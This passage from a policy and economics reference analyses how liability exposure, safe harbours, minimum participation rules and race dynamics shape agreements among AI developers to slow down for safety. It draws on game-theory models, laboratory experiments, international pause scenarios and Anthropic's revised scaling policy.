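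The charge is more useful when participants intend to stay safe even if one developer refuses. At a 60% chance of disaster, a holdout earns 60 against such a participant and would earn 50 by joining honestly, so a charge above 10 removes its reason to stay out. A larger agreement is likely to face this situation, since its members can't all abandon it whenever one firm declines to sign.

Like the earlier tax on holdouts, the charge doesn't make participants comply. If developers who broke their pledges kept their protection, every developer would pledge, skip the precautions and earn 30, so the sanction for breach is still needed.

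Over-regulation is less of a problem if a holdout's exposure depends on what it does. Liability for actual harm is better than a penalty for not taking precautions, which would just punish unsafe conduct again, though only outside the agreement. The expected cost of liability rises with the risk. Suppose an unsafe holdout has to pay the equivalent of 30 per round, but only if a disaster happens. At a 20% chance of disaster, it pays 6 on average. Two unsafe holdouts earn 54 each, still more than 50, so they stay out. At a 60% chance, it pays 18 on average, so a holdout racing a safe participant earns 42 and would rather join. The regulator doesn't have to know which of the two risks applies.

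The threat of a lawsuit works only if the developer can pay damages. In the model, a disaster destroys everything the developer won in the race, so it can pay only if it has other assets or insurance.

The more closely exposure follows harmful conduct, the less reason a careful developer has to join. In the model, safe developers never cause disasters, so a safe holdout would owe nothing and would gain nothing from a safe harbour. In practice, courts make mistakes, and proving that one took proper care is expensive. Sparing careful developers that risk and expense may be worth a good deal to them, but it would be a weaker inducement than protection from a charge on every holdout.

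### Paying developers to join or to comply

Of these models, the one that pays players for joining is the closest to participants-only protection. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (Han, 2021) studies how an institution should divide a limited budget between encouraging players to join an agreement and making them keep it. Two players play a single prisoner's dilemma rather than a race. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both defect, each gets nothing. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Before playing, each can pledge to cooperate. If both pledge, they share the cost of setting up the agreement.

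Suppose the institution has a budget of 2 per player and spends all of it on compliance. If it punishes cheats, honest pledging can compete with other strategies only while the agreement costs less than 2. If it rewards players that keep their pledges, the limit rises to 6. Two honest participants get 1 each from cooperating, so without a reward neither would pay more than 1 for its half of the cost. Punishing cheats more heavily doesn't change this, because players that never join never face the punishment. A reward of 2 raises each participant's gain to 3, so the pair can bear a total cost of 6.

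Han then let the institution spend part of its budget on rewarding anyone willing to join, whether or not they later cheated. This often increased cooperation, especially when the institution spent the rest on punishing cheats. The best share to spend on rewards for joining rose with the cost of the agreement. With a budget of 1 and a cost of 0.5, however, the institution did better when it spent nothing on these rewards.

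If the institution spends too much of its budget on encouraging participants to join, it attracts cheats. A participant gains 1 by cheating, so the penalty for cheating has to exceed 1. With a budget of 2, the payoffs imply that the institution can spend just under half on joining before cheating becomes worthwhile. Doing so would raise the highest workable cost of the agreement from 2 to almost 6, about as high as with rewards for compliance alone (this reference's own calculation). With a budget of 1, the institution has nothing left to spend on joining.

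Unlike a payment for joining, shielding participants from legal risk need not use up an enforcement budget. A government could protect participants generously and still punish breaches severely. But protection that a developer keeps after cheating has the same effect as the payment for joining in Han's model, and the penalty for a breach must outweigh what the developer gains from breaching.

Han also assumes that a given sum changes a player's payoff by the same amount whether the institution spends it on rewards or punishment. In practice, rewards may become expensive once most players comply, whereas a punishment that deters everyone is seldom used.

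Two later papers suggest that the best division depends heavily on the setting. In *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives*, Flores and Han (2024) simulated 10,000 players on a grid who contributed to a common fund in groups of five. The agreement took effect only if enough of the group pledged, and players outside it received neither fines nor rewards. When cheats were fined, cooperation was most common if the agreement needed nearly everyone in the group to pledge, whereas rewards for compliance made cooperation common whatever the required number. In some games with low returns and light fines, cheats displaced honest participants, holdouts displaced cheats because holdouts paid no fines, and honest participants then displaced holdouts, restarting the cycle.

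*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) examines how an institution should split its budget between encouraging firms to join an agreement and enforcing it. In the model, two firms choose between a more and a less profitable technology. They do best by choosing different ones, but a firm that pledges to do so may break its word. With a budget of 1 per firm and an agreement that also cost 1, the best share to spend on joining depended on the profits at stake. When the better technology brought in 6 and the other 2, coordination fell steadily as more was spent on joining if the institution rewarded compliance. If it punished cheats instead, coordination was low throughout, with a slight peak when about 20% was spent on joining. When the better technology brought in only 3, rewards worked well until joining took up more than 90% of the budget,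 while punishment worked best when joining took up about 60%.

The paper's results are more mixed than its abstract, which describes rewards as consistently better than punishment. In the first of these games, punishment often did slightly better when the institution spent a moderate share on joining. The firms in this model try to avoid choosing the same product, which is quite unlike slowing down for safety, so none of these percentages would transfer to an AI agreement.

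## How many developers must join

A pledge between two developers fails if either refuses, but a larger group may carry on without the one that refuses. Under a minimum participation rule, the pledge binds nobody until a stated number of developers have joined. The rule is meant to ensure that any one developer's refusal would again make the pledge fail. Whether it works depends on what the remaining members would do if somebody refused.

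### The smallest group worth keeping

In an invented example, separate from the earlier one about testing, five developers each decide whether to join a safety agreement. Joining costs a developer $10 million. Each developer that joins gives each of the five, itself included, a benefit of $4 million. For now, holdouts take no business from participants. The results are in millions of dollars.

| Developers that join | Each participant gets | Each holdout gets |
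|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | 6 | 16 |
| 5 | 10 | – |

A developer that joins alone loses 6, so nobody does, although each of the five would gain 10 if all joined. If its choice doesn't change what the others do, a developer does 6 better by staying out, however many others join. It saves 10 and gives up only the 4 it would have gained from its own joining.

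But a developer's choice may change what the others do. As in Dawson and Segerson's model, the self-enforcing group is the smallest one that benefits its members, which here has three. If one of the three leaves, the other two would lose 2 each by carrying on, so they disband and the one that left gets 0 instead of 2. With four members, any one of them can leave and get 12 instead of 6, because the other three still gain by carrying on.

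McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, give a general formula in which the number of members is the cost of joining divided by the benefit that each joiner brings to each member, rounded up. Here 10/4 is 2.5, so the group has three members. Under this formula, a more valuable agreement attracts fewer members. If each joiner gave everyone 6 instead of 4, two developers would be enough and the other three could stay out. In the laboratory, however, Burger and Kolstad (2008) found that groups grew when the benefits were higher. The formula is therefore a better guide to when members can safely leave than to how many will join.

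### When holdouts take business from participants

AI developers compete for customers, so suppose that each holdout also takes 3 from each participant.

| Developers that join | Each participant gets | Each holdout gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −18 | 7 |
| 2 | −11 | 14 |
| 3 | −4 | 21 |
| 4 | 3 | 28 |
| 5 | 10 | – |

One holdout leaves the four participants with 3 each, and two holdouts leave the three participants with −4 each. The smallest group worth keeping therefore rises from three to four, and the agreement can tolerate only one holdout instead of two. That holdout gets 28, compared with the 10 it would get by joining.

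Competition also triples the exposure needed to make everyone join. If the other four have joined, a developer that joins gives up the 12 it could have taken from them. If they have stayed out, it loses 12 to them. If only some have joined, the forgone gain and the loss still add up to 12. Joining costs a developer 10, returns 4 and leaves it 12 worse off in the market, a net cost of 18 whatever the others do. In the earlier condition for joining, C is 10 and competition raises A from −4 to 8. A safe harbour must therefore remove an exposure of more than 18 to bring in all five, compared with more than 6 without competition.

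### Why a rule requiring all five is hard to believe

The five developers could instead agree that nobody is bound unless all of them join. If everyone believes this, each developer will join, because it gets 10 if it joins and 0 if it doesn't. Developers might choose this rule themselves if they don't yet know which of them would be the holdout. When only four join, they get 3 each and the holdout gets 28, so the average is 8. When all five join, each gets 10.

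Countries often choose minimum participation rules for their treaties. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) shows that parties who set the threshold themselves can settle on one that binds. Brau and Carraro cite a count of 122 environmental treaties, all but two of which had a minimum participation rule. The rule required a certain number of countries to join in 81 of them, every negotiating country in 22, and a certain number plus some further condition in 17. Brau and Carraro knew of no equivalent in agreements among firms.

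If four developers sign and the fifth refuses, the four must, under the rule, give up the agreement and get nothing. They would get 3 each by carrying on, and they can do so by signing the same text again with a lower threshold. The fifth developer can foresee this, so it expects to get 28 by refusing, and it stays out.

A rule requiring four developers is easier to believe. If one of the four left, the other three would lose 4 each by carrying on, so they would want to stop. The rule requires only what they would do anyway, but it also means that a developer loses nothing by signing early. Without the rule, the first developer to join would lose 18 until others followed.

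A government could make a higher threshold more believable by putting it in a statute, which the four developers can't rewrite. But the government might then be tempted to lower it, since four careful developers are better than none.

### What a required developer can demand

If the rule requiring all five developers to sign really holds, the other four get 10 each if the last one signs and nothing otherwise. The last developer could therefore demand concessions worth up to 40 in return for signing, such as lighter testing or a later deadline. Any of the five could be last, so each has a reason to wait.

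If the other four would carry on without it, the fifth developer can still bargain. Joining lowers its own result from 28 to 10, a loss of 18, but raises the other four from 3 to 10 each, a combined gain of 28. Any payment from the four between 18 and 28 therefore leaves all five at least as well off as when one stays out. The fifth developer ends with at least 28 and each of the others with at most 5.5, so the developer that resisted longest does best. If the concession is a weaker safety duty instead of money, the fifth developer may also bring the others less than the 4 they were counting on.

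A threshold based on size gives the largest members the power to block an agreement. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, needed at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of 1986 consumption, according to *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011). Under a two-thirds rule, any party with more than a third of the total can block the agreement alone. A threshold based on AI developers' computing power would ensure that the agreement covered the firms that matter most, but it could give the largest of them a veto.

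### Protection that doesn't rely on a threat to disband

Suppose every holdout faces an exposure of 20 and participants face none. If the other four have joined, the fifth developer gets 28 − 20 = 8 by staying out and 10 by joining, so it joins even though it knows the others would carry on without it. It also has little power to demand concessions, because the others know it would lose by staying out.

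A smaller exposure can reduce participation (this reference's own calculation). Suppose the exposure is 5, and developers also face it if their agreement collapses. Three participants would get −4 each by carrying on and −5 each by disbanding, so they carry on. A member of a group of four can therefore leave without causing the other three to disband, and it gets 21 − 5 = 16 by leaving instead of 3 by staying. The safe harbour has reduced the self-enforcing group from four developers to three.

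| Exposure that participants escape | Size of the self-enforcing group |
|---|---|
| Less than 4 | 4 |
| 4 to less than 11 | 3 |
| 11 to less than 18 | 2 |
| More than 18 | 5 |

Protection makes participants more willing to tolerate holdouts, and at exposures up to 18 this outweighs its effect on the holdouts. A government that can create only a modest exposure should therefore combine the safe harbour with a minimum participation rule. If protection starts only when four developers have joined, a group of three would bear the exposure of 5 along with the holdouts. The three would disband, since they would get −5 by doing so and −9 by carrying on, so no member of a group of four could leave without ending the agreement. The fifth developer would still stay out, since it would get 23 by doing so and 10 by joining.

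### Benefits that grow as more firms join

The analysis so far assumes that joining spares a developer the same exposure no matter how many others have joined. Brau and Carraro studied benefits that grow with membership. In their model, identical firms sell the same product, and each cut in pollution by one signatory lowers the expected production costs of all signatories. This might happen because signatories share methods or because the cut makes a costly law less likely. Firms that don't sign get a fraction β of the saving.

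In Brau and Carraro's model, the benefit is a pure public good if β is 1, and an agreement then forms only under an industry target. The benefit was also a pure public good in the first version of the five-developer example, but three developers joined because each expected the others to disband if it left. In Brau and Carraro's model, a firm expects the others to stay if it leaves, unless they couldn't meet an industry target without it.

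If β is below 1, signatories keep part of the benefit for themselves, and that part grows as more firms sign. Suppose K firms sign and each cuts pollution by e. A signatory's cost per unit of output falls by (K − δ)e, where δ reflects the extra cost of taking part. A holdout's cost falls by βKe. Signatories therefore have lower production costs than holdouts only if

K > δ/(1 − β)

With δ at 0.6, this takes more than three firms if holdouts get 80% of the benefit, and more than six if they get 90%. The number needed to make signing worthwhile is at least this high, because signatories also pay for the pollution cuts. No firm wants to go first, but once enough have signed, all the others want to sign too. An agreement therefore forms only if a minimum participation rule, or something like it, gets the firms past the critical number. The agreement doesn't need a credible threat to disband,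 because past that number a firm loses by leaving even if the others carry on.

A safe harbour from lawsuits could work this way because courts may compare a holdout's care with that of its rivals, so its exposure may rise with each developer that joins. In the five-developer example with competition, suppose it rises by 7 with each new member. With two members, a holdout's exposure is 14, less than the 18 it would cost to join, so the third developer stays out. With three members, the exposure is 21, so the fourth joins and then the fifth. A rule requiring four members would then be enough to bring in all five.

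Brau and Carraro also found that the regulator may do better by requiring each signatory to make a minimum cut in pollution. A firm that chooses its own cut ignores what the cut saves its rivals, so it cuts too little. With five signatories and δ at 0.6, one more unit of cuts by a single firm saves that firm 0.4 on each unit it produces, while one more unit by all five saves each of them 4.4. If cutting pollution is cheap enough, a required minimum can benefit the environment, customers and even the firms' profits, although lower costs also lead firms to produce more, which pushes down the price. A duty to share methods for testing AI systems might help every developer in this way. A duty to delay a release probably wouldn't, because one developer's delay does little to lower another's costs.

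Members may also want to keep other firms out, because in the model they have a cost advantage only if some firms don't join. Brau and Carraro therefore recommend that the regulator keep membership open to every firm. They cite a case in which European competition officials struck down a term that reserved some advantages of Eco-Emballages, a packaging-waste scheme, for its original members.

### Experiments on participation rules

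A rule requiring everyone to join can fail because of a single refusal, so a lower threshold might produce more agreements. Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, tested this with 196 students in Hamburg, who played ten rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, every student received 20 units and could put any of them into a common fund, which paid each of the four 0.4 units for every unit contributed. Students could also join an agreement that forced its members to contribute all 20 units. The ratio of cost to benefit was 2.5, as in the five-developer example, so an agreement needed at least three members to be worth keeping. If all four joined, each got 32 units, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. If three joined and the fourth contributed nothing, the members got 24 each and the fourth student got 44.

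| Participation rule | Rounds with an agreement | Rounds with all four as members | Average contribution out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four must join | 57% | 57% | 13.6 |
| Three are enough | 44% | 9% | 9.3 |
| All four must join, but three are enough on a second try | 53% | 35% | 12.4 |

The lower threshold did not produce more agreements, and the differences in how often they formed could have been due to chance. But it allowed more free riding, so contributions fell.

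The version with a second try resembles the case in which four developers sign again without the fifth. Students knew that a refusal would lead to an easier rule, and all four students joined less often than when there was no second try, though the difference was only weakly significant. All four still joined in about a third of the rounds, many more than when three were enough from the start. The prospect of a second try seems to weaken a rule requiring everyone without making it useless.

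An intermediate threshold may be the worst choice. In the 2008 experiment, McEvoy and colleagues put 160 students into groups of ten and reshuffled the groups after each of 13 rounds. Agreements formed in 96% of rounds when three members were enough and compliance was automatic, and in 62% when the agreement needed six. Joining also cost about twice as much in the six-member version, so the threshold may not explain the whole fall. Two versions with the same costs, in which members could breach and faced random audits, allow a cleaner comparison. Agreements formed in 54% of rounds with a threshold of six and in 88% with a threshold of ten. The average number of students who contributed rose from 2.5 to 6.3, although roughly three in ten members breached in both versions.

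McEvoy and colleagues suggest that students resented or envied the holdouts. When exactly six joined, a holdout earned 26 and a member who complied earned 11 at most. When all ten had to join, no agreement could have a holdout.

Later evidence supports this explanation. In the 2011 experiment, McEvoy and colleagues had 72 people in groups of six vote on the threshold before deciding whether to join. When every contribution was useful, groups chose to require all six members in 86 of 120 rounds, and all six joined in 82 of those. In another version, contributions beyond the third brought no benefit, so three members were enough and the other three could free ride. Groups chose a threshold of three in 59 of 120 rounds, but an agreement formed in only 28 of them.

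In 29 of the 31 failures, someone who had voted for a threshold of three or more refused to join when the agreement would fail without them. In 18 of these cases, the person had voted for exactly three. Where all players had the same payoffs, such a refusal left the person with 10 instead of 13.5 and kept the holdouts from getting 23.5. McEvoy and colleagues attribute the refusals to a dislike of unequal results. But the same six people played together for 20 rounds, so some may have refused to get a turn as a holdout later. Under either motive, relying on a few required members is risky, because they may block an agreement that would benefit them.

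Companies may care less than students about a rival's undeserved gain. But an AI developer that stays out can take its rivals' customers, whereas holdouts in these experiments took nothing from the members. The gap in the five-developer example, where a participant gets 3 and the holdout gets 28, is also much wider than the gaps that led people in the experiments to refuse.

Asking less of members may not persuade holdouts to join. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that agreements with lighter duties attracted no additional members. More people joined and members contributed more when each member proposed a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal bound them all, although any one member could then lower the standard for everyone.

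## When rivals outside the agreement undo it

An agreement can attract enough developers to take effect and still collapse because of one that never joined. The danger is greatest when the reward for finishing first is large, the holdout is close behind, participants will be careful only as long as others are, and the holdout can't be penalised.

A large prize can make a developer race even when it expects a net loss from racing. In an invented example, a developer's rivals will race whatever it does. If the developer stays out, there is a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100. Racing raises that chance to 52% but gives the developer a one-in-five chance of a prize worth 40. It loses 50 on average by staying out and 44 by racing, so it races, although it would lose nothing if nobody raced.

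*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds such a "suicide region" in a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms race at an expected loss once there are more than a critical number of them. Fear of catastrophe doesn't stop them, because a catastrophe would hurt them whether they raced or not. A penalty that falls only on firms that race might stop them. The developer in the example would stay out if racing carried an exposure of more than 6.

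The effect of a delay depends on the gap between developers. A developer two years ahead can spend three months on extra testing and still finish first, but one only a month ahead would probably lose its lead.

A single holdout can also set off a chain of departures. Suppose one of four participants will tolerate no unsafe rivals, another will tolerate one, another two and another three. One holdout drives out the least tolerant participant. That makes two unsafe rivals, so the next participant leaves, and so on until nobody is left. All four would have stayed if the holdout had joined.

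### A race in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave under this kind of pressure. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished and 338 were included in the main analysis. Each participant played a company racing against one other. In every round, both players earned a small sum and chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them a step and a half.

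| Player's choice | Earnings if the rival is safe | Earnings if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and players didn't know when it would end. Whoever had gone further won 100, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had been unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version.

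Players chose unsafe development about 56% of the time, counting from the second round, whether the maximum was 60% or 90%. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that players would be safer with 90%. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The unsafe share was higher, at 64%, in the 10% version, which the researchers added after seeing how people behaved in the other two.

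The design may explain why the higher risk made so little difference (this reference's own calculation). Two players who choose safely in all nine rounds of a race tie and get 59 each. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 90%, one unsafe round in nine brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so the player averages about 99. With a maximum of 60%, the average is about 103. Both averages are well above 59 because the smallest lead wins the whole prize, while the penalty grows only gradually with each unsafe choice. An agreement among closely matched AI developers could have the same weakness if its penalties were proportional to the size of the breach.

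All the findings about rivalry come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest is that a player's odds of being unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had been unsafe in the previous round. This fits the idea of participants who are careful only while others are. It doesn't prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both depend on everything that happened earlier in the race.

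The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest analysis, if both players had been safe in the previous round, each step by which a player trailed raised its odds of being unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. Among players that had themselves been unsafe in the previous round, leaders were more likely to be unsafe again, by the same analysis's estimates. The experiment also had no agreement to join, and a setback hurt only the player that suffered it. It can therefore show how rivals provoke each other into unsafe choices, but not whether a safe harbour would make those choices less likely.

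### When two firms slow down by themselves

Following a rival can also support restraint, since a firm that expects its rival to copy it has a reason to stay safe. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down for this reason without government involvement. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what that knowledge can handle. If it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

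The result depends on how large this risk is compared with the profit from going faster. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's profit rises by 2 for each unit of capability it adds and falls by 1 for each unit its rival adds. Safety knowledge advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each adds an extra half unit of capability per period, which raises its profit growth by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. If a firm slows down while its rival races anyway, it gives up 0.5 × 2 = 1 in profit growth. The values 0.5 and 1 separate three cases.

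| Risk of disaster per period while racing | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both race or both keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects |
| Above 1 | Both can keep pace with safety, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium |

At a risk of 0.9, keeping pace is worth about 16% more to each firm than racing. But if a firm expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too. The firms could therefore get stuck in a race that neither wants. An agreement could help them out of it without outside penalties, by changing what each expects the other to do.

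Faster safety research lowers both boundaries, because the firms give up less by keeping pace with it. If safety knowledge advanced at 80% of full speed, the boundaries would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. A joint programme of safety research might therefore make a pacing agreement easier to sustain, as well as making the technology safer.

Secrecy has the opposite effect. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see each other's progress only when a new model goes on sale, so a firm that races secretly builds a lead before its rival can respond. In the example, firms can tolerate a delay about seven times as long when the risk is 0.9 as when it is 0.6 (this reference's own calculation, with a constant risk beyond the safe level). Above 1, they can keep pace however long the delay. Firms therefore need to disclose their progress much earlier when the risk is moderate than when it is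 severe, because they have less to fear from a race.

### Why a pledge on speed may fail

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Its model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable throughout this period. Reaching the end of the period earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them stand to gain.

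Suppose the labs consider delaying by one more month. If V is the amount by which the delay reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe, and r is the monthly rate at which labs discount the future, the labs as a group should accept the delay when V is at least r. They needn't worry about the prize, because one of them will win it anyway. A single lab in a race accepts the delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

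Here N is the number of labs, κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of what all the labs stand to gain. With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The lab counts only its own third of the reduction in risk, which triples the first term to 0.75%. The second term, which accounts for the lab's worse odds of winning, is 7.5%. A month of delay is therefore worthwhile to a racing lab only if it reduces the risk by at least about 8.3%, whereas 0.25% would be enough for the group.

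| Labs | Share of computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A voluntary pledge to follow the common rule fails because, at that slow pace, each lab would gain by speeding up. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much a lab must stand to lose to prevent this (this reference's own calculation). The first month a lab gained by breaking the pledge would raise the value of its stake by about 2.7%, so for a lab with $100 billion at stake, a safe harbour would have to put about $2.7 billion at risk to deter it from gaining that month.

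These numbers are illustrative and don't measure the actual race. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that three racing labs would spend 50% on capability. If the head start mattered half as much, they would spend 8% and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%. The finding that the pledge fails is more robust than the estimated size of the effect, because it requires only a lab that counts all of its own gain but only part of the danger.

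### Why the models disagree

The two models give different results mainly because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other. A firm that speeds up gains only until its rival notices, and may then lose the benefits of a safe pace for good. Gan's labs choose once, so a lab that breaks the pledge never faces retaliation. The rewards also differ. Fudenberg and Koh's firms earn profits continuously and can catch up later, whereas Gan's labs compete for one prize that goes mostly to those who arrive early.

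A pledge between AI developers is therefore more likely to hold while progress is visible and a decisive breakthrough is far away. Near the breakthrough, a threat to speed up later becomes a weaker deterrent, as retaliation did in the earlier model of a short race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds a similar pattern with verification, which slows the race during development but makes the final stage less stable. A safe harbour that worked for several years could therefore still fail when it mattered most, unless holdouts faced greater exposure as the breakthrough approached.

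In their AGI paper, the Chicago and Vanderbilt economists Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms rises, each puts more into speed. But one firm may be able to slow the others by credibly committing to safety. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, rivals should respond by slowing down too, which can leave every firm better off. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have the same effect.

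Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, its rivals' response depends on the size of the prize. The slowdown improves the rivals' odds of winning. If the prize makes up most of what they could gain, they then have less to gain from more speed, so they slow down as well. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. With only two labs, however, a prize of any size makes the rival slow down. With three, the prize must be worth more than 3 times what each lab has at stake apart from it, and with four, more than 8 times. One lab's restraint therefore becomes a less reliable way to slow its rivals as the number of labs grows. Even when rivals slow down, Gan finds that one lab's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does.

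| Model | What each firm chooses | What a lead brings | What happens to voluntary restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Its speed at every moment | Higher profits while the lead lasts | Can hold if the risk is high and progress is visible |
| Gan | One research share for the whole period | Better odds of a single prize | A pledge fails, since each lab gains by speeding up |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | A division of resources between speed and safety | A better chance of reaching AGI first | One firm's credible commitment can slow others |

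### A rival in another country

A foreign developer may be hard to watch and punish. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. This learning closes about 11% of the remaining gap each month and, at the start, accounts for 81% of the follower's progress.

If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, not six. It would need less than eight at its initial pace, but it slows down as the gap closes because it has less to learn. A government can therefore slow its own developers for a while without losing the lead. If it slows them too much for too long, the follower overtakes them.

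Restraint in one country can also raise the risk for the world. Gan tests a monthly ceiling on risk and a rule that keeps the models used for research behind the newest ones. Both make a catastrophe less likely in the leading country but more likely worldwide if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader mostly late in the race, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to catch up. The world then has two dangerous programmes instead of one, and Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. An agreement among domestic developers would do better to require most of the delay early.

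If both countries pause, neither falls behind and both face less danger. But each could gain by advancing in secret, so each must be able to detect the other doing so in time to respond. That becomes harder the longer the pause lasts, because computing power keeps growing. In Gan's example it doubles every six months, so after two years the follower has 16 times as much. Because of diminishing returns, its own research runs only four times as fast. The capability gap hasn't changed, but the follower could now close it in less than half the time.

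| Months into the pause | Months a secret advance needs to catch up | Monitoring needed, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 18.9 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The last column is this reference's own calculation, based on Gan's finding that cutting the catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4 requires 2.7 times as much monitoring. The two countries will pay for monitoring only while it costs no more than either gains from the pause. In the example, monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving its cost extends the pause to 31.8 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends the pause to 25.5 months by making cooperation more valuable.

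All these periods are much shorter than the five-year pause in Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. The exact dates depend on assumed values for what each country gains. The finding that a secret advance takes less time as computing power grows is more reliable. In this model, the countries could prevent that by also ceasing to add computing power, since a secret advance would then take as long in the fifth year as in the first.

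### Which penalties can reach a foreign developer

A safe harbour can attract a foreign developer only if the developer has something to lose in the countries that offer it, such as revenue from customers there. Suppose joining would cost the developer $50 million a year. If it earned $30 million a year from those customers, even certain exclusion from the market would not make it join. If it earned $80 million, a threat of exclusion would work as long as the chance of the government carrying it out was above 63%. Access to a large market is therefore a stronger inducement for a company that sells worldwide than for one that sells mainly at home.

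Lawsuits have a similar limit. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that well-designed private liability can deter unsafe deployment, even when the worst outcome would be human extinction. But a foreign developer with no assets within a court's reach has much less reason to worry about liability.

Losing advanced chips could hurt a developer far more than losing some customers, because it needs the chips to compete anywhere. But the threat gives it a reason to join only if joining restores the supply. If a government bans sales to every company in a country, careful and careless companies there both lose the chips. The ban may slow them all, but it gives none of them a reason to sign. A supply rule that worked as a safe harbour would allow sales to foreign developers that accepted inspection and bar sales to those that refused. Even then, a developer's own government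 might forbid it to accept inspection.

Denying chips to a holdout could slow it down but also make it less careful. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on the number of firms. With few firms, as UChicago Harris explains, more resources can make development safer because firms spend some of them on safety. Participants therefore have to weigh the extra time they gain against the danger of a less careful holdout.

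A domestic safe harbour can still encourage domestic developers to join when no penalty can reach a foreign one, but the agreement will fail if too many developers stay out. In the earlier example of five developers competing for customers, the participants could carry on with one holdout but not with two. If one foreign developer stayed out, the safe harbour would therefore have to persuade every domestic developer to join.

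A safe harbour's conditions could also concentrate on measures that take away little of the participants' lead. Protecting models and research from theft is a good candidate, since the follower in Gan's model gets most of its early progress from the leader. If participants could stop all of this learning, the follower would need about 20 months to catch up with a halted leader instead of 12 (this reference's own calculation). No security is that good, and much of what a follower learns comes from published research. But even a partial improvement would give participants more time for testing, whereas a duty to delay would use up some of their lead.

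### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic has already made one of its commitments depend on its rivals. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's report that month, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

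The immediate reason, according to the headline, was to avoid slowing down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader case that September, when he called on the whole industry to slow its progress. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that leaders of the largest labs agreed the pace was too fast but said none of them could slow down alone. A lab that paused while the others continued could lose years of work, and the world would be no safer. Amodei also thought that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement were unlikely.

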